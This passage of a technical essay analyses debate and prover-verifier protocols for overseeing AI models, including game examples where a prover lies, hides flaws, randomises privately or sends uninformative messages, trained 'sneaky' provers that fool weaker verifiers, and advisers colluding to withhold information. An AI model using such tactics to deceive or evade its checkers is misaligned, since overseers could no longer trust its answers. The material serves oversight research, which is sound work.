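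Honesty isn't dominant for Bob either. If Alice wrongly answers "yes" and then calls every estimate too low, she ends with 0 against an honest Bob. If Bob instead starts at probability 1 and is honest afterwards, she earns 1/4 for her answer but loses 1/2 on her first bet. Her total is then -1/4, so his lie gains him 1/4.

The completeness proof shows that honesty is Bob's best response to an honest Alice with a stable argument. If Alice is dishonest, Bob may not be able to be fully honest, because she can raise subclaims that neither of them can settle, but he needs only estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth. If Bob could correctly answer every subclaim that any Alice might raise, and the evidence in the last round were genuine, he could hold every Alice to 1/ρ^(d+1) with one strategy. The order of commitment would then not matter, but it does because Bob's computing power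 is limited.

A small experiment in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) suggests that a capable Bob may be hard to train. Guan and Hou trained language models with one to eight billion parameters as provers and estimators on questions about long reading passages. A stronger language model stood in for the human judge and labelled the subclaims as true or false. They trained the estimator directly on these labels, and more often than the prover. In the one-billion-parameter version, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with a trained three-billion-parameter model, its estimates were close to 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. Under the rules described above, if Bob gives the original question 50%, Alice's first reward is the same for either answer, so it no longer favours the truth.

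Guan and Hou used a different reward, however, and the judge model's labels were noisy, so the estimator sometimes learned from wrong answers. Their one-billion-parameter prover barely changed during training. The experiment is therefore evidence of a weak follower, but it doesn't show a leader learning to exploit one.

### A game in which the order decides whether Alice lies

The next example is invented and much simpler than the protocol. In it, changing who sees what makes Alice go from being honest to always lying. Alice can be honest, or she can lie and hide the flaw in place A or place B. Bob has time to check only one place. The entries are Alice's payoffs, and the game is zero-sum.

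| | Bob checks A | Bob checks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 1 | 1 |
| **Lie, flaw in A** | 0 | 3 |
| **Lie, flaw in B** | 3 | 0 |

Both of the theorem's guarantees have counterparts here. Honesty earns 1 whatever Bob does. Each lie has a check that reduces its payoff to 0, though no single check works against both lies.

If Alice commits to a row and Bob sees it, he always finds the flaw, so either lie earns her 0 and she does best by being honest. If they choose at the same time, she can toss a coin to decide where to put the flaw, which earns her 0 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 1.5 wherever Bob checks. Since this is more than honesty earns her, she lies in every equilibrium. Bob can hold her average to 1.5, but no lower, by tossing a coin too.

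What Bob sees matters as well as who goes first. Conitzer points out that committing to a mixed strategy differs from choosing at random which pure strategy to commit to. In the second case, the follower sees the result of the draw before he acts, so the leader gains nothing by randomising.

| Order of play | Alice's best strategy | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits, and Bob sees where the flaw is | Honesty | 1 |
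| Alice commits to a coin toss, and Bob knows only the odds | Lying | 1.5 |
| Both choose at once and may randomise | Lying | 1.5 |
| Bob commits to one check, and Alice sees it | Lying | 3 |

### Why the minimax theorem does not settle the matter

Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of commitment doesn't affect the value of a finite zero-sum game in which both players may randomise. Lipton and Young write in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that going first and revealing one's mixed strategy "is not a disadvantage". Prover-estimator debate is a finite zero-sum game, so it may seem odd that its main result requires Alice to commit first.

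Von Neumann's theorem concerns the two middle rows of the table, where the payoffs are equal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a result like the first row, because they define a strategy as a single function, and the follower sees the leader's function before choosing his own. Without randomising, going first never helps a player, so Alice's payoff is lowest in the first row (1) and highest in the last (3), with the value of the randomised game (1.5) in between.

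They also define Bob's strategies relative to Alice's, as circuits of limited size that may query her functions at every step. A Bob built for one of her functions can therefore query that function. If she secretly draws one of several functions at random, that mixed strategy is not in her set, and the soundness theorem doesn't guarantee that any Bob can counter it.

This could matter in practice, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. A single network can also randomise deliberately if it has a random input. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) studies zero-sum games between neural networks, which may have no minimax solution if each player is one network. The proof finds an equilibrium between mixtures of networks, shows that small mixtures come close to it, and replaces each small mixture with one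 larger network. The paper's examples are image generation and strategy games rather than debate, but the last step suggests that a sufficiently large Alice could randomise among many ways of arguing.

Whether that helps her depends on whether Bob receives the same random input. If he does, the input is in effect part of the question, so Alice is again a single function that he can query. The soundness theorem then applies to her as long as her permitted set includes that function. If he doesn't, he is in the position described in the second row.

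The invented game overstates the danger because it combines Alice's answer and her hiding place in one choice, whereas the protocol rewards them separately. Alice can earn more in the later rounds by hiding a flaw well, and she can still collect the reward for a true answer if Bob's first estimate is right. A private coin toss therefore doesn't by itself make lying optimal, but it does undermine the bound on what a lying Alice can earn, which the equilibrium proof depends on.

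### Would a mixture of estimators work?

Like Alice, Bob can randomise, so perhaps one random mixture of estimators would do well against every Alice, and he would not need to move second. By von Neumann's theorem, such a mixture exists exactly when, for every mixture of Alice's strategies, Bob has an estimator that keeps her expected payoff low.

The invented game fails this condition. By tossing a coin to choose his check, Bob limits Alice's expected payoff from either lie to 1.5. That is less than the 3 she can get against a fixed check, but still more than she gets from honesty. If an undetected lie were worth 1.5 instead of 3, the coin toss would limit the expected payoff to 0.75. Honesty would then be Alice's best strategy even if Bob committed first, as long as she knew only the odds of his toss and not the result. With two hiding places, randomizing is enough only if an undetected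 lie is worth less than twice as much as honesty. The gap is much wider in the protocol. With ρ = 2 and d = 1, honesty is worth 1/4, while the rewards over all the rounds add up to 1.75.

The soundness theorem covers each Alice separately, so it doesn't show whether the condition holds for prover-estimator debate. One could try to extend the proof to a known mixture of m functions by having Bob query all m and track which ones are consistent with the debate so far, which would make his computation about m times as large. But by a bound that Lipton and Young prove, the number of functions in Alice's best mixture may grow in proportion to the size of Bob's computation. Tracking them all would then push Bob past the size limit that determined m. This extension is therefore circular, though a different proof might succeed.

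The same bound gives an idea of what a mixture of Bobs would cost if a good one exists. If the opponent has c pure strategies, a player can come within a fraction ε of the payoff range of the best possible result by choosing uniformly from a list of

k ≥ ln(c) / (2ε²)

pure strategies, possibly with repeats. The proof draws k strategies at random from the optimal mixture. Against any one strategy of the opponent's, the average over the list is unlikely to be off by more than ε. With k this large, the chances of failure against all c strategies add up to less than 1, so at least one list must work against all of them.

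In the invented game, Alice has three strategies and the payoffs range from 0 to 3. To come within 0.1 of the best result, the formula gives a list of 495 checks, although a list of two (A and B) is already optimal. For a more realistic case, suppose Alice is a network with a billion 16-bit parameters, which allows 2^(16 billion) different functions. With ρ = 2, d = 3 and a tolerance of 0.00125 (the margin in the earlier example with those settings), the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ Bobs. The logarithm keeps this number from being astronomically larger, and a much shorter list might be enough, as it is in the small game. Still, nobody could train or store a list of estimators anywhere near that long.

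Bob doesn't need a stored list if a simple rule can generate his random choices, as the random draw of a subclaim does in the newer protocol of Li and colleagues. Bob calculates the probabilities for the draw from the argument in front of him, so he doesn't need a copy of Alice, and the same rule works against every possible Alice.

That protocol has two features that the invented game lacks. First, wherever Alice puts the flaw, Bob's draw follows it with probability at least 1/ρ at each level. Second, an honest Alice always wins, so an undetected lie never gives her a higher payoff than the truth. Changing both 3s in the game to 1s has the same effect. If Bob then tosses a coin, Alice gets at most ½ on average by lying and 1 by being honest. The newer protocol handles the same class of stable problems, so the need for Alice to lead comes from how prover-estimator debate rewards the players,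 not from the problems themselves.

### What Bob has to know about Alice

Bob may know less than Alice even when he replies as well as he can, and her incentive to be honest can then fail even if she leads. Suppose that Bob cannot tell certain questions apart, that the answer to 70% of them is "yes", and that Alice knows which. Take ρ = 2 and d = 1 again, and let Bob recognise the right answer once he sees her subclaims. The accurate opening estimate is then 0.7 for every question, so Alice does best by answering "yes" each time, which makes her wrong on 30% of the questions. She can still win her later bets because she knows whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

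Bob might try to protect himself by giving a different estimate, but this doesn't make honesty optimal. The table gives Alice's average payoff if she always identifies the direction of his error correctly.

| Share of questions Alice answers "yes" | Bob says 0 | Bob says 0.7 | Bob says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70% (all answers true)** | 0.425 | 0.355 | 0.325 |
| **90%** | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
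| **100%** | 0.350 | 0.385 | 0.400 |

If Alice commits first, she should expect the lowest payoff in each row. Honesty then earns her 0.325, but answering "yes" to 90% of the questions earns her 0.375, the most she can guarantee herself. She therefore commits to wrong answers on at least 20% of the questions, even though Bob responds optimally given what he knows.

If Bob can query Alice, this advantage disappears. He asks a copy of her whether it would call an estimate of 0.7 too high or too low. The reply reveals the true answer, which he adopts as his estimate. Honesty now earns 0.25, and the 90% strategy earns at most 0.2. Bob's access to Alice's function in the soundness theorem therefore gives him her knowledge as well as saving him computation.

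The 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving did not state this condition explicitly. Irving conceded the omission when a commenter asked about a case where only Alice knows where the flaw is, saying they had assumed for years that the two debaters have similar heuristics and computing power. He wrote that any result of this kind needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant".

Using two copies of the same model doesn't guarantee the condition, because Alice can create private knowledge during the debate. She could pick two large primes at random, multiply them and build a subclaim around the product. She would know the factors, but a fresh copy of her that saw only the product would not, so querying the copy wouldn't help Bob find the flaw. He would need to see her random choices or the notes where she recorded them.

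## Prover-verifier games: the same equilibrium concept with the other player leading

In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to commit first. In the prover-verifier games of Anil and colleagues, a prover that commits first does best by sending useless messages, and the guarantee holds only if the verifier commits first. The verifier in these games is also the judge, and it learns to judge while the prover learns to persuade it.

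The prover sees a yes-or-no question and sends one message. The verifier sees the question and the message, and gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Training rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the correct answer is. Both players therefore gain from a good proof when the correct answer is "yes", but when it is "no", the prover gains only by deceiving the verifier.

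Each player's loss is −log₂ of the probability the verifier assigns to the answer that player is rewarded for. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0 bits, 50% gives 1 bit, and 1% gives 6.64 bits. The verifier has less computing power than the prover, but it may be able to check a proof that it could not have found. The aim is a verifier that is complete and sound.

### Eight orders of play

Before the verifier answers, the prover chooses a strategy (in practice, the weights of a neural network), the verifier chooses one, and the players learn the question. If the two players choose at the same time, they can learn the question before or after choosing. If one chooses first, they can also learn it between the two choices. Since either player can go first, there are eight possible games.

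| Order | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | – |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | – |
| Both at once, then question | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | The prover sends uninformative messages |
| Question, then both at once | No | The verifier learns one answer |
| Question, verifier, prover | No | The verifier learns one answer |
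| Question, prover, verifier | No | The verifier learns one answer |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | The verifier learns one answer |

In the last four games, the verifier knows the question when it chooses its strategy, so it can choose "always say yes" if the answer is yes and "always say no" otherwise. This strategy achieves zero loss on that question without checking anything, so we can't tell from the equilibrium how the verifier would handle another question.

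In these four games, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, because it already gives the verifier zero loss and the prover can't gain against a verifier that answers correctly. Anil and colleagues also write that such a protocol need not be an equilibrium, which seems too pessimistic. However, many useless pairs of strategies are equilibria too.

### A game with two questions

The four remaining games differ in who leads, and a small example from the paper's proofs shows the effect. There are two equally likely questions, 0 and 1. The answer to question 0 is "no", and the answer to question 1 is "yes". The verifier cannot see which question it has and must rely on the prover's message. The prover can only report the question truthfully or always send a blank.

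Suppose the verifier either checks the message or tosses a coin. If it checks, it gives "yes" a probability of 99% after the message "1" and 1% after anything else. If it tosses a coin, it always gives "yes" a probability of 50%. The table shows the average losses in bits, with the prover's first, and lower is better.

| | Verifier checks | Verifier tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| **Prover reports the question** | 3.33, 0.01 | 1, 1 |
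| **Prover sends a blank** | 6.64, 3.33 | 1, 1 |

If the verifier leads and commits to checking, the prover does best by reporting the question, since this at least gets it a "yes" on question 1. The verifier's loss is then 0.01, compared with 1 for tossing a coin, so it commits to checking.

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, it is an equilibrium for the prover to send informative messages and the verifier to check them. It is also an equilibrium for the prover to send blank messages and the verifier to toss a coin. The prover gains nothing from informative messages if the verifier ignores them, and the verifier has nothing to check if the messages are blank. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, because neither player can start using a proof system alone.

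Suppose the prover leads. If it reports the question, the verifier checks and the prover's loss is 3.33. If it sends blanks, the verifier tosses a coin and the prover's loss is only 1. The prover therefore commits to blanks, and the verifier answers no better than chance. The paper calls this "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

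The 1% matters because without it, the prover's loss on question 0 is infinite whatever it sends. This happens in the paper's version, where the verifier rejects with complete certainty. The prover's average loss is then infinite too, so a prover that has to choose before it learns the question has no reason to help with question 1. The verifier-leading result requires either that the prover help anyway or that the verifier have a small amount of doubt. Anil and colleagues add such doubt in their training experiments.

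The general proof that verifier-leading equilibria are complete and sound follows the example. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has at least one complete and sound strategy. If it commits to that strategy, the prover can do no better than to supply correct proofs for true claims, and the verifier's loss is zero. A verifier that rejects some provable claim or accepts some false one has a positive loss, so it would do better to switch. Conversely, neither player can gain by deviating from a complete and sound pair of strategies, so the pair is an equilibrium. For the same reason, it is also a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

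### Why a leading prover hides what it knows

A leading prover has to account for how its messages affect the verifier's trust. Suppose the prover always sends blanks, and the verifier gives blanks a 50% chance of "yes" but accepts the message "1". If the prover starts reporting question 1 half of the time it comes up and the verifier doesn't change, the prover's average loss falls from 1 to 0.75. But a blank is now evidence for "no", because some "yes" cases no longer produce one. A verifier that adjusts will give blanks only a one-in-three chance of "yes", which raises the prover's loss to 1.19.

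In the simultaneous game, the prover treats the verifier as fixed, so each small step towards honest reporting increases its reward. When the prover leads, the same step reduces its reward. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, moves the prover in opposite directions in the two games. The prover ends up reporting every "yes" in the simultaneous game when the verifier learns faster, and sending only blanks in the prover-leading game.

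The logarithm causes the pull towards blanks, but a different reward would not make the leading prover honest. Suppose the verifier must answer "yes" or "no", the prover earns 1 for each "yes", and 30% of the claims are true. The prover can commit to endorsing all the true claims and slightly fewer than three sevenths of the false ones. It then endorses about 60% of the claims, and just over half of those are true, so the verifier does best by accepting them. The prover gets nearly twice as many acceptances as there are true claims, while the verifier is correct about 70% of the time, roughly the same as if it always answered "no".

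### Testing a verifier against new provers

Anil and colleagues trained small networks in the simultaneous version because computing the follower's response to each change in the leader takes a lot of computation. Since every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, they could look for a Nash equilibrium and then test whether it was also a verifier-leading one. They tested this by freezing the verifier and attacking it in two ways. One attack kept training the prover, which matches the game where the verifier leads and the prover chooses before it learns the question. The other searched directly for the most convincing message on each question, which matches the game where the prover chooses after learning it.

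In one task, the networks had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image. The verifier could look at only part of the image, so the prover had to tell it where to look. If the image had a plus of the colour the prover was arguing for, the prover learned to send the position of that plus. If not, it sent the position of the most similar-looking patch, and the verifier learned to reject it. The verifier accepted no false claims from a prover with extra training, and its precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) was 0.99 against messages optimised one by one.

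Anil and colleagues also trained a verifier with a prover that always argued for the right answer. When they attacked this verifier, it accepted every false claim, because it had learned to rely on the prover's messages and none of those in training were dishonest. The quality of the strategy the verifier commits to therefore depends on the prover it trained with. The result for the adversarially trained verifier comes from the best of four training runs, at the point in training where the verifier was most robust, so it shows that training can produce a robust verifier but not how reliably.

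### Which player should lead

| | Prover-verifier game | Prover-estimator debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Verifier | Prover (Alice) |
| **Payoffs** | Both can gain at once | Zero-sum |
| **Who earns more by being right** | The verifier, directly | Alice, once Bob responds well |
| **Final judge** | The verifier, which is learning | A person, whose standards are fixed |
| **If the prover leads** | Messages carry no information | Alice answers truthfully |

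When Alice leads in prover-estimator debate, she earns more by telling the truth, because she gets almost nothing for a lie if Bob responds well. In a prover-verifier game, however, the prover earns the same when the verifier answers "yes", whether the claim is true or false. If the prover leads, the verifier's best reply is to use any information the prover provides, which hurts the prover whenever the right answer is "no".

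Making the prover-verifier game zero-sum would not help, because a verifier that earned the opposite of what the prover earns would answer "no" to everything. The verifier has to gain from accepting true claims, and on those claims its interests coincide with the prover's. This shared interest is also why the order of play affects the outcome so strongly. In a zero-sum game where players can mix strategies freely, von Neumann's theorem implies that the order does not change the value.

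The two designs are more alike than the table suggests, because both put the judge's standard first. In prover-estimator debate, the person who judges the last question doesn't adapt to Alice or Bob, so the judge has in effect committed before either of them. Alice commits next, and Bob responds. In the prover-verifier game, the verifier takes the judge's place. A debate designer can treat the standard as given, while the designer of a prover-verifier game has to train it and hope that the prover doesn't shape it during training.

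The follower also has more to do in a prover-verifier game. Bob only has to keep a lying Alice from profiting, but this follower has to both provide proofs of true claims and look for false proofs that the verifier accepts. If it can't find proofs, even a perfectly sound verifier answers "no" to true claims. Training also doesn't push the verifier to fix weaknesses that the follower can't find.

### Checkable solutions to school mathematics

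Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the idea with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They had noticed that a model trained only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems began to write solutions that people could hardly follow. They wanted solutions that a much smaller model could check, hoping that people could check them too.

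Their prover writes a whole solution and chooses the answer itself. The same model plays two roles, with different instructions for each. The "helpful" prover has to produce correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover has to produce wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier scores each solution for how likely it is to be correct.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, when the verifier leads, an equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness. Completeness here means that the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions. The theorem requires that a prover always gets more reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, it gets more for a more convincing one. Soundness follows because the verifier has zero loss in equilibrium. If it gave some wrong solution a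 positive score, the sneaky prover would submit that solution and the verifier's loss would be positive.

Training alternated between the two players over several rounds:

1. Train the verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. Train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the new verifier's scores and on whether the answer is right.
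3. Add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start again, with both models reset to their original weights.

The verifier and the prover trained on separate halves of the problems. Only the verifier's training data changed from one round to the next.

The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds, though this did not hold for every verifier. Kirchner and colleagues tested each one by training new sneaky provers against it, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers pretrained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the last of the five rounds. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and verifiers pretrained with as much compute as the prover did not become more robust.

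To test whether people could follow the solutions, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each one. They excluded four participants who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, they judged them as well as they judged the original model's solutions, while the prover solved more problems. The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results.

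Making solutions readable reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that this prover was 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct.

### Where the mathematics experiment departs from the theorem

The theorem lets the prover use any deterministic rule that assigns a solution to each problem, but language models can represent only some of these rules, and they generate text partly at random. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which is what training a small verifier has to achieve. Kirchner and colleagues say that training the prover and verifier in alternation can at best find an approximate, local equilibrium, in which small changes of strategy bring little or no gain.

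The most effective reward violated the theorem's condition that a helpful prover always earn more for a correct solution than for a wrong one. It gave a flat −1 to every solution that the verifier scored below average, so a helpful prover could earn −1 for a correct but unconvincing solution and −0.1 for a wrong one that looked slightly better than average.

A reward that followed the theorem more closely worked less well. With it, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in the fourth round than in the second. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics. Consistent with this, a very small classifier could separate helpful from sneaky solutions throughout this training, whereas with the more effective reward it could hardly do so by the last round.

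The verifier in these experiments is not a full Stackelberg leader either. It goes first in each round, but it trains on the mistakes of earlier provers, whereas such a leader would choose its strategy by anticipating the next prover's response. More rounds can partly compensate by covering more kinds of attack. All the training used problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues leave problems without known answers to later work.

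### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss in accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another turn its work into a solution that people can check. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They train a solver only to be right, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a checkable form and must keep its answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learns to score the output of both translators.

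Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier leads, the equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translations of correct answers, not that all the answers be correct. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, and a sound verifier rejects it.

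| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which preserved almost all of the solver's accuracy. The comparison with ordinary training may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could explain some of its poor accuracy.

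They report only two rounds of training and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translations generally became shorter and more structured, and the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round. Their training reward also differs from the theorem's. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for making the answer look more convincing than average, whereas in the theorem a more convincing faithful translation always earns more. This may help the verifier, but it means the translator no longer argues as well as it can for every answer.

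### When the verifier is allowed to make mistakes

All these theorems require a verifier that never accepts a false claim. Interactive proofs in computer science usually allow a small chance of error. With one prover and an efficient verifier, they can settle only problems in NP if the verifier never accepts a false claim, but they can settle everything in PSPACE if errors are possible and there are many rounds.

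In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) asked whether the link between equilibria and good proofs still holds when errors are possible. They call a proof system valid if its highest error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. Their Proposition 7 states that in a one-message game, a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity.

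Their counterexample has four questions, numbered 0 to 3, and the odd ones have the answer "yes". The verifier always accepts the message "1", accepts "2" with probability 5/8 and "0" with probability 3/8, and never accepts "3". One available prover sends "1" for odd questions and "0" for even ones. The verifier then accepts every true claim, and no available prover can get a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time, so the system is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the prover does better by sending "2" for question 2. This is a mild failure, since the system is still valid after the switch.

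The other half of the counterexample is meant to show an equilibrium that isn't valid, but it does not work as printed. In the supposed equilibrium, the prover sends the number of the question, and the verifier always accepts "1" but only sometimes accepts "3". The prover has another available strategy that is the same except that it sends "1" for question 3. The verifier would then always accept on question 3, so the original strategy was not a best response.

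A simpler invented example shows that the underlying concern is still justified. It has one true claim and two false ones, and the prover's messages make no difference. Rule A accepts every claim except false claim 1, and rule B accepts every claim except false claim 2. The verifier can mix these rules with "always yes" and "always no".

| | Share of questions | Accepted by half A, half B | Accepted by half A, half "always no" |
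|---|---|---|---|
| **True claim** | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| **False claim 1** | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| **False claim 2** | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| **Verifier's average loss** | | 0.9 bits | 0.2 bits |
| **Sum of highest error rates** | | 0.5 | 1 |

The mixture of A and B is valid, but the other mixture minimises the verifier's average loss because false claim 1 comes up so often. A leading verifier therefore commits to the other mixture, which treats the true claim and false claim 2 identically.

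Hammond and Adam-Day change the game in two ways. First, the verifier and the prover exchange several messages, so the verifier can ask randomly chosen questions. The extra rounds extend the range of problems from NP to PSPACE. Second, the losses depend on the worst case instead of the average. The verifier minimises the sum of its highest error rates on true and false claims, which in the example makes it choose the mixture of A and B. The prover tries to keep the error rate on true claims low and the one on false claims high. These worst-case losses restore the link between valid proof systems and equilibria. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a proof system is valid in this game if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium.

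The theorem's approximation can be loose. If the best available system has error rates that add up to 0.1, the theorem allows the prover a slack of 0.9. The result separates systems that provide some evidence from those that provide none, and users would have to repeat a weak but valid proof many times to rely on it.

Finding the worst case is also hard in training, since a network sees only a sample of questions. Hammond and Adam-Day propose adding an adversary that searches for the questions with the largest errors, but their experiments use simpler methods. In one experiment, GPT-4o models argued about whether a Python program met its specification, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether it did. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Exchanges over several rounds improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. This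 gain and that of a version with two provers were the largest. A different training method then made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of the earlier gain may have been due to how that verifier was trained.

### Several leaders and one user

Users of commercial AI systems often cannot commit first, because companies release models with fixed behaviour and users then decide how to use them. Economists use the term Bayesian persuasion for the case in which one informed adviser commits first. The prover that endorsed 60% of claims when only 30% were true is a standard example. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) asks whether several such advisers can keep each other honest.

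In Collina and colleagues' model, the advisers all have the same information and simultaneously commit to how they will converse. The user sees these commitments, talks to the advisers and then acts. The advisers care about what the user does, and each may have a different bias. The main assumption, called market alignment, is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs matches the user's payoff, apart from a constant and an error of at most ε.

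Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, each sponsoring one system. Each system's payoff is the patient's health, plus a bonus if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug, or minus the same amount if the doctor prescribes the rival's. The biases cancel, so the average of the two payoffs is the patient's health.

Now suppose the advisers' commitments lead to an average health score of 0.7, while full information would lead to 0.9. The advisers' average payoff is then also 0.7. If either adviser disclosed everything, the doctor would choose the best treatment and the average payoff would rise to 0.9. At least one adviser would therefore gain 0.2 or more by disclosing everything, so the original commitments are not an equilibrium. In general, Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε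 worse than with one perfectly aligned adviser. This version of the result requires that any single adviser could tell the user enough to find the best action.

They also consider a user who tries every adviser and then relies only on the best one. With market alignment, competition to be chosen gives a similar guarantee without that requirement. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this game to many users, and compares advisers that must treat all users alike with advisers that can commit to a separate way of conversing with each one.

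Competition helps only with biases that differ between advisers. If both drug companies profit whenever the doctor prescribes something instead of nothing, their biases no longer cancel, and both may recommend drugs the patient doesn't need. The equilibrium also assumes that each adviser decides alone. Two companies could both gain by agreeing to withhold the same information, and neither the theorem nor the user's best response rules this out.

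## Training language models towards a leader-follower equilibrium

Equilibrium theorems describe finished strategies, but training has to find them through many small changes to a network's weights. To approach a Stackelberg equilibrium, training has to reward the leader for how well it does against a follower that has already adapted to it. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates in which he plays an approximate best response.

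### Why the follower has to learn faster

The small game in which an unchecked lie earns Alice 2 shows what happens otherwise. If she lies with probability x and Bob checks with probability q, she earns 1 + x(1 − 2q) on average. Suppose she starts by lying 10% of the time and he starts by never checking. Each player then repeatedly adjusts their own probability in proportion to how much they would gain from the change. Lying earns Alice more at first, so she lies more often. This gives Bob a reason to check, and once he checks more than half the time, she starts lying less. She ends up honest at every speed in the table, but she may lie a lot before then.

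| Bob's learning speed compared with Alice's | Alice's highest rate of lying |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 100% |
| Equal | 51% |
| 5 times | 24% |
| 25 times | 14% |

If training stops too early, the designers are left with an Alice who still lies.

Because debate is zero-sum, Alice doesn't have to predict how Bob will react to her next update. As leader, she wants to maximise u₁(a, β(a)), where β(a) is Bob's best response. If the strategies vary smoothly, the slope of this payoff is

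∂u₁/∂a + ∂u₁/∂b × β′(a).

Bob has already made Alice's payoff as low as he can, so a tiny change in his strategy has almost no effect on it, and the second term is zero. Alice can therefore treat Bob as fixed during each update, as long as he returns to his best response before the next one. This shortcut can fail when both players can gain at once, as in the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues, where anticipating the verifier's reaction reverses the direction in which the prover learns.

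Extra updates can't give Bob everything the theory assumes he has. In the game with two hiding places, if Alice tosses a coin, Bob learns only that both places are equally likely, even after training for a long time, and she still earns more by lying than by being honest. In the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate, Bob can query Alice's strategy. Designers would have to provide similar access separately, for instance by showing Bob her hidden reasoning.

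### Self-play and no-regret learning

In symmetric self-play, both sides learn at the same pace, often as copies of one model, so there is no leader. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after debaters trained this way. The researchers measured a debater's skill by its win rate against other checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). But a model that beats all its earlier versions may still lose to an opponent trained against it.

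No-regret learning has stronger guarantees. After T rounds, Alice's external regret is

max over k of Σ u₁(k, bₜ) − Σ u₁(aₜ, bₜ),

which is how much more she would have earned by playing the best single strategy k in every round. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, explain where this leads. If both players' average regret goes to zero, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over pairs of moves, and neither player could gain by committing to one fixed move before the draw. Internal regret measures what a player would have gained by replacing one move with another wherever it occurred. If both players keep this low, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither wants to deviate even after learning which move the draw has given them.

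In a two-player zero-sum game, low external regret also brings the players' average strategies close to von Neumann's minimax solution. In the game with two hiding places, Alice's average play therefore approaches lying every time. But play in any single round can be far from the average. In matching pennies, the players can keep switching between heads and tails in response to each other while their averages settle at one half. A developer usually releases one set of weights from late in training, and that model may play very differently from the average.

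The number of possible messages is another obstacle. Chen and colleagues' 2023 analysis adds random noise to the payoffs and gives each player an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. Regret then grows in proportion to √(T ln N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of possible messages. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and messages are 1,000 bits long, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes about 280,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. Without the noise, no efficient algorithm achieves low regret in general. The analysis counts each call to the oracle as a single step, but for a language model, finding a best reply could take a whole training run.

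### Leader-follower training with neural networks

No general theorem guarantees that these training schedules reach a Stackelberg equilibrium when the players are large neural networks. Training can stall where no small change to the weights helps, even though a large one would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that designers can use standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games, but they report no training runs.

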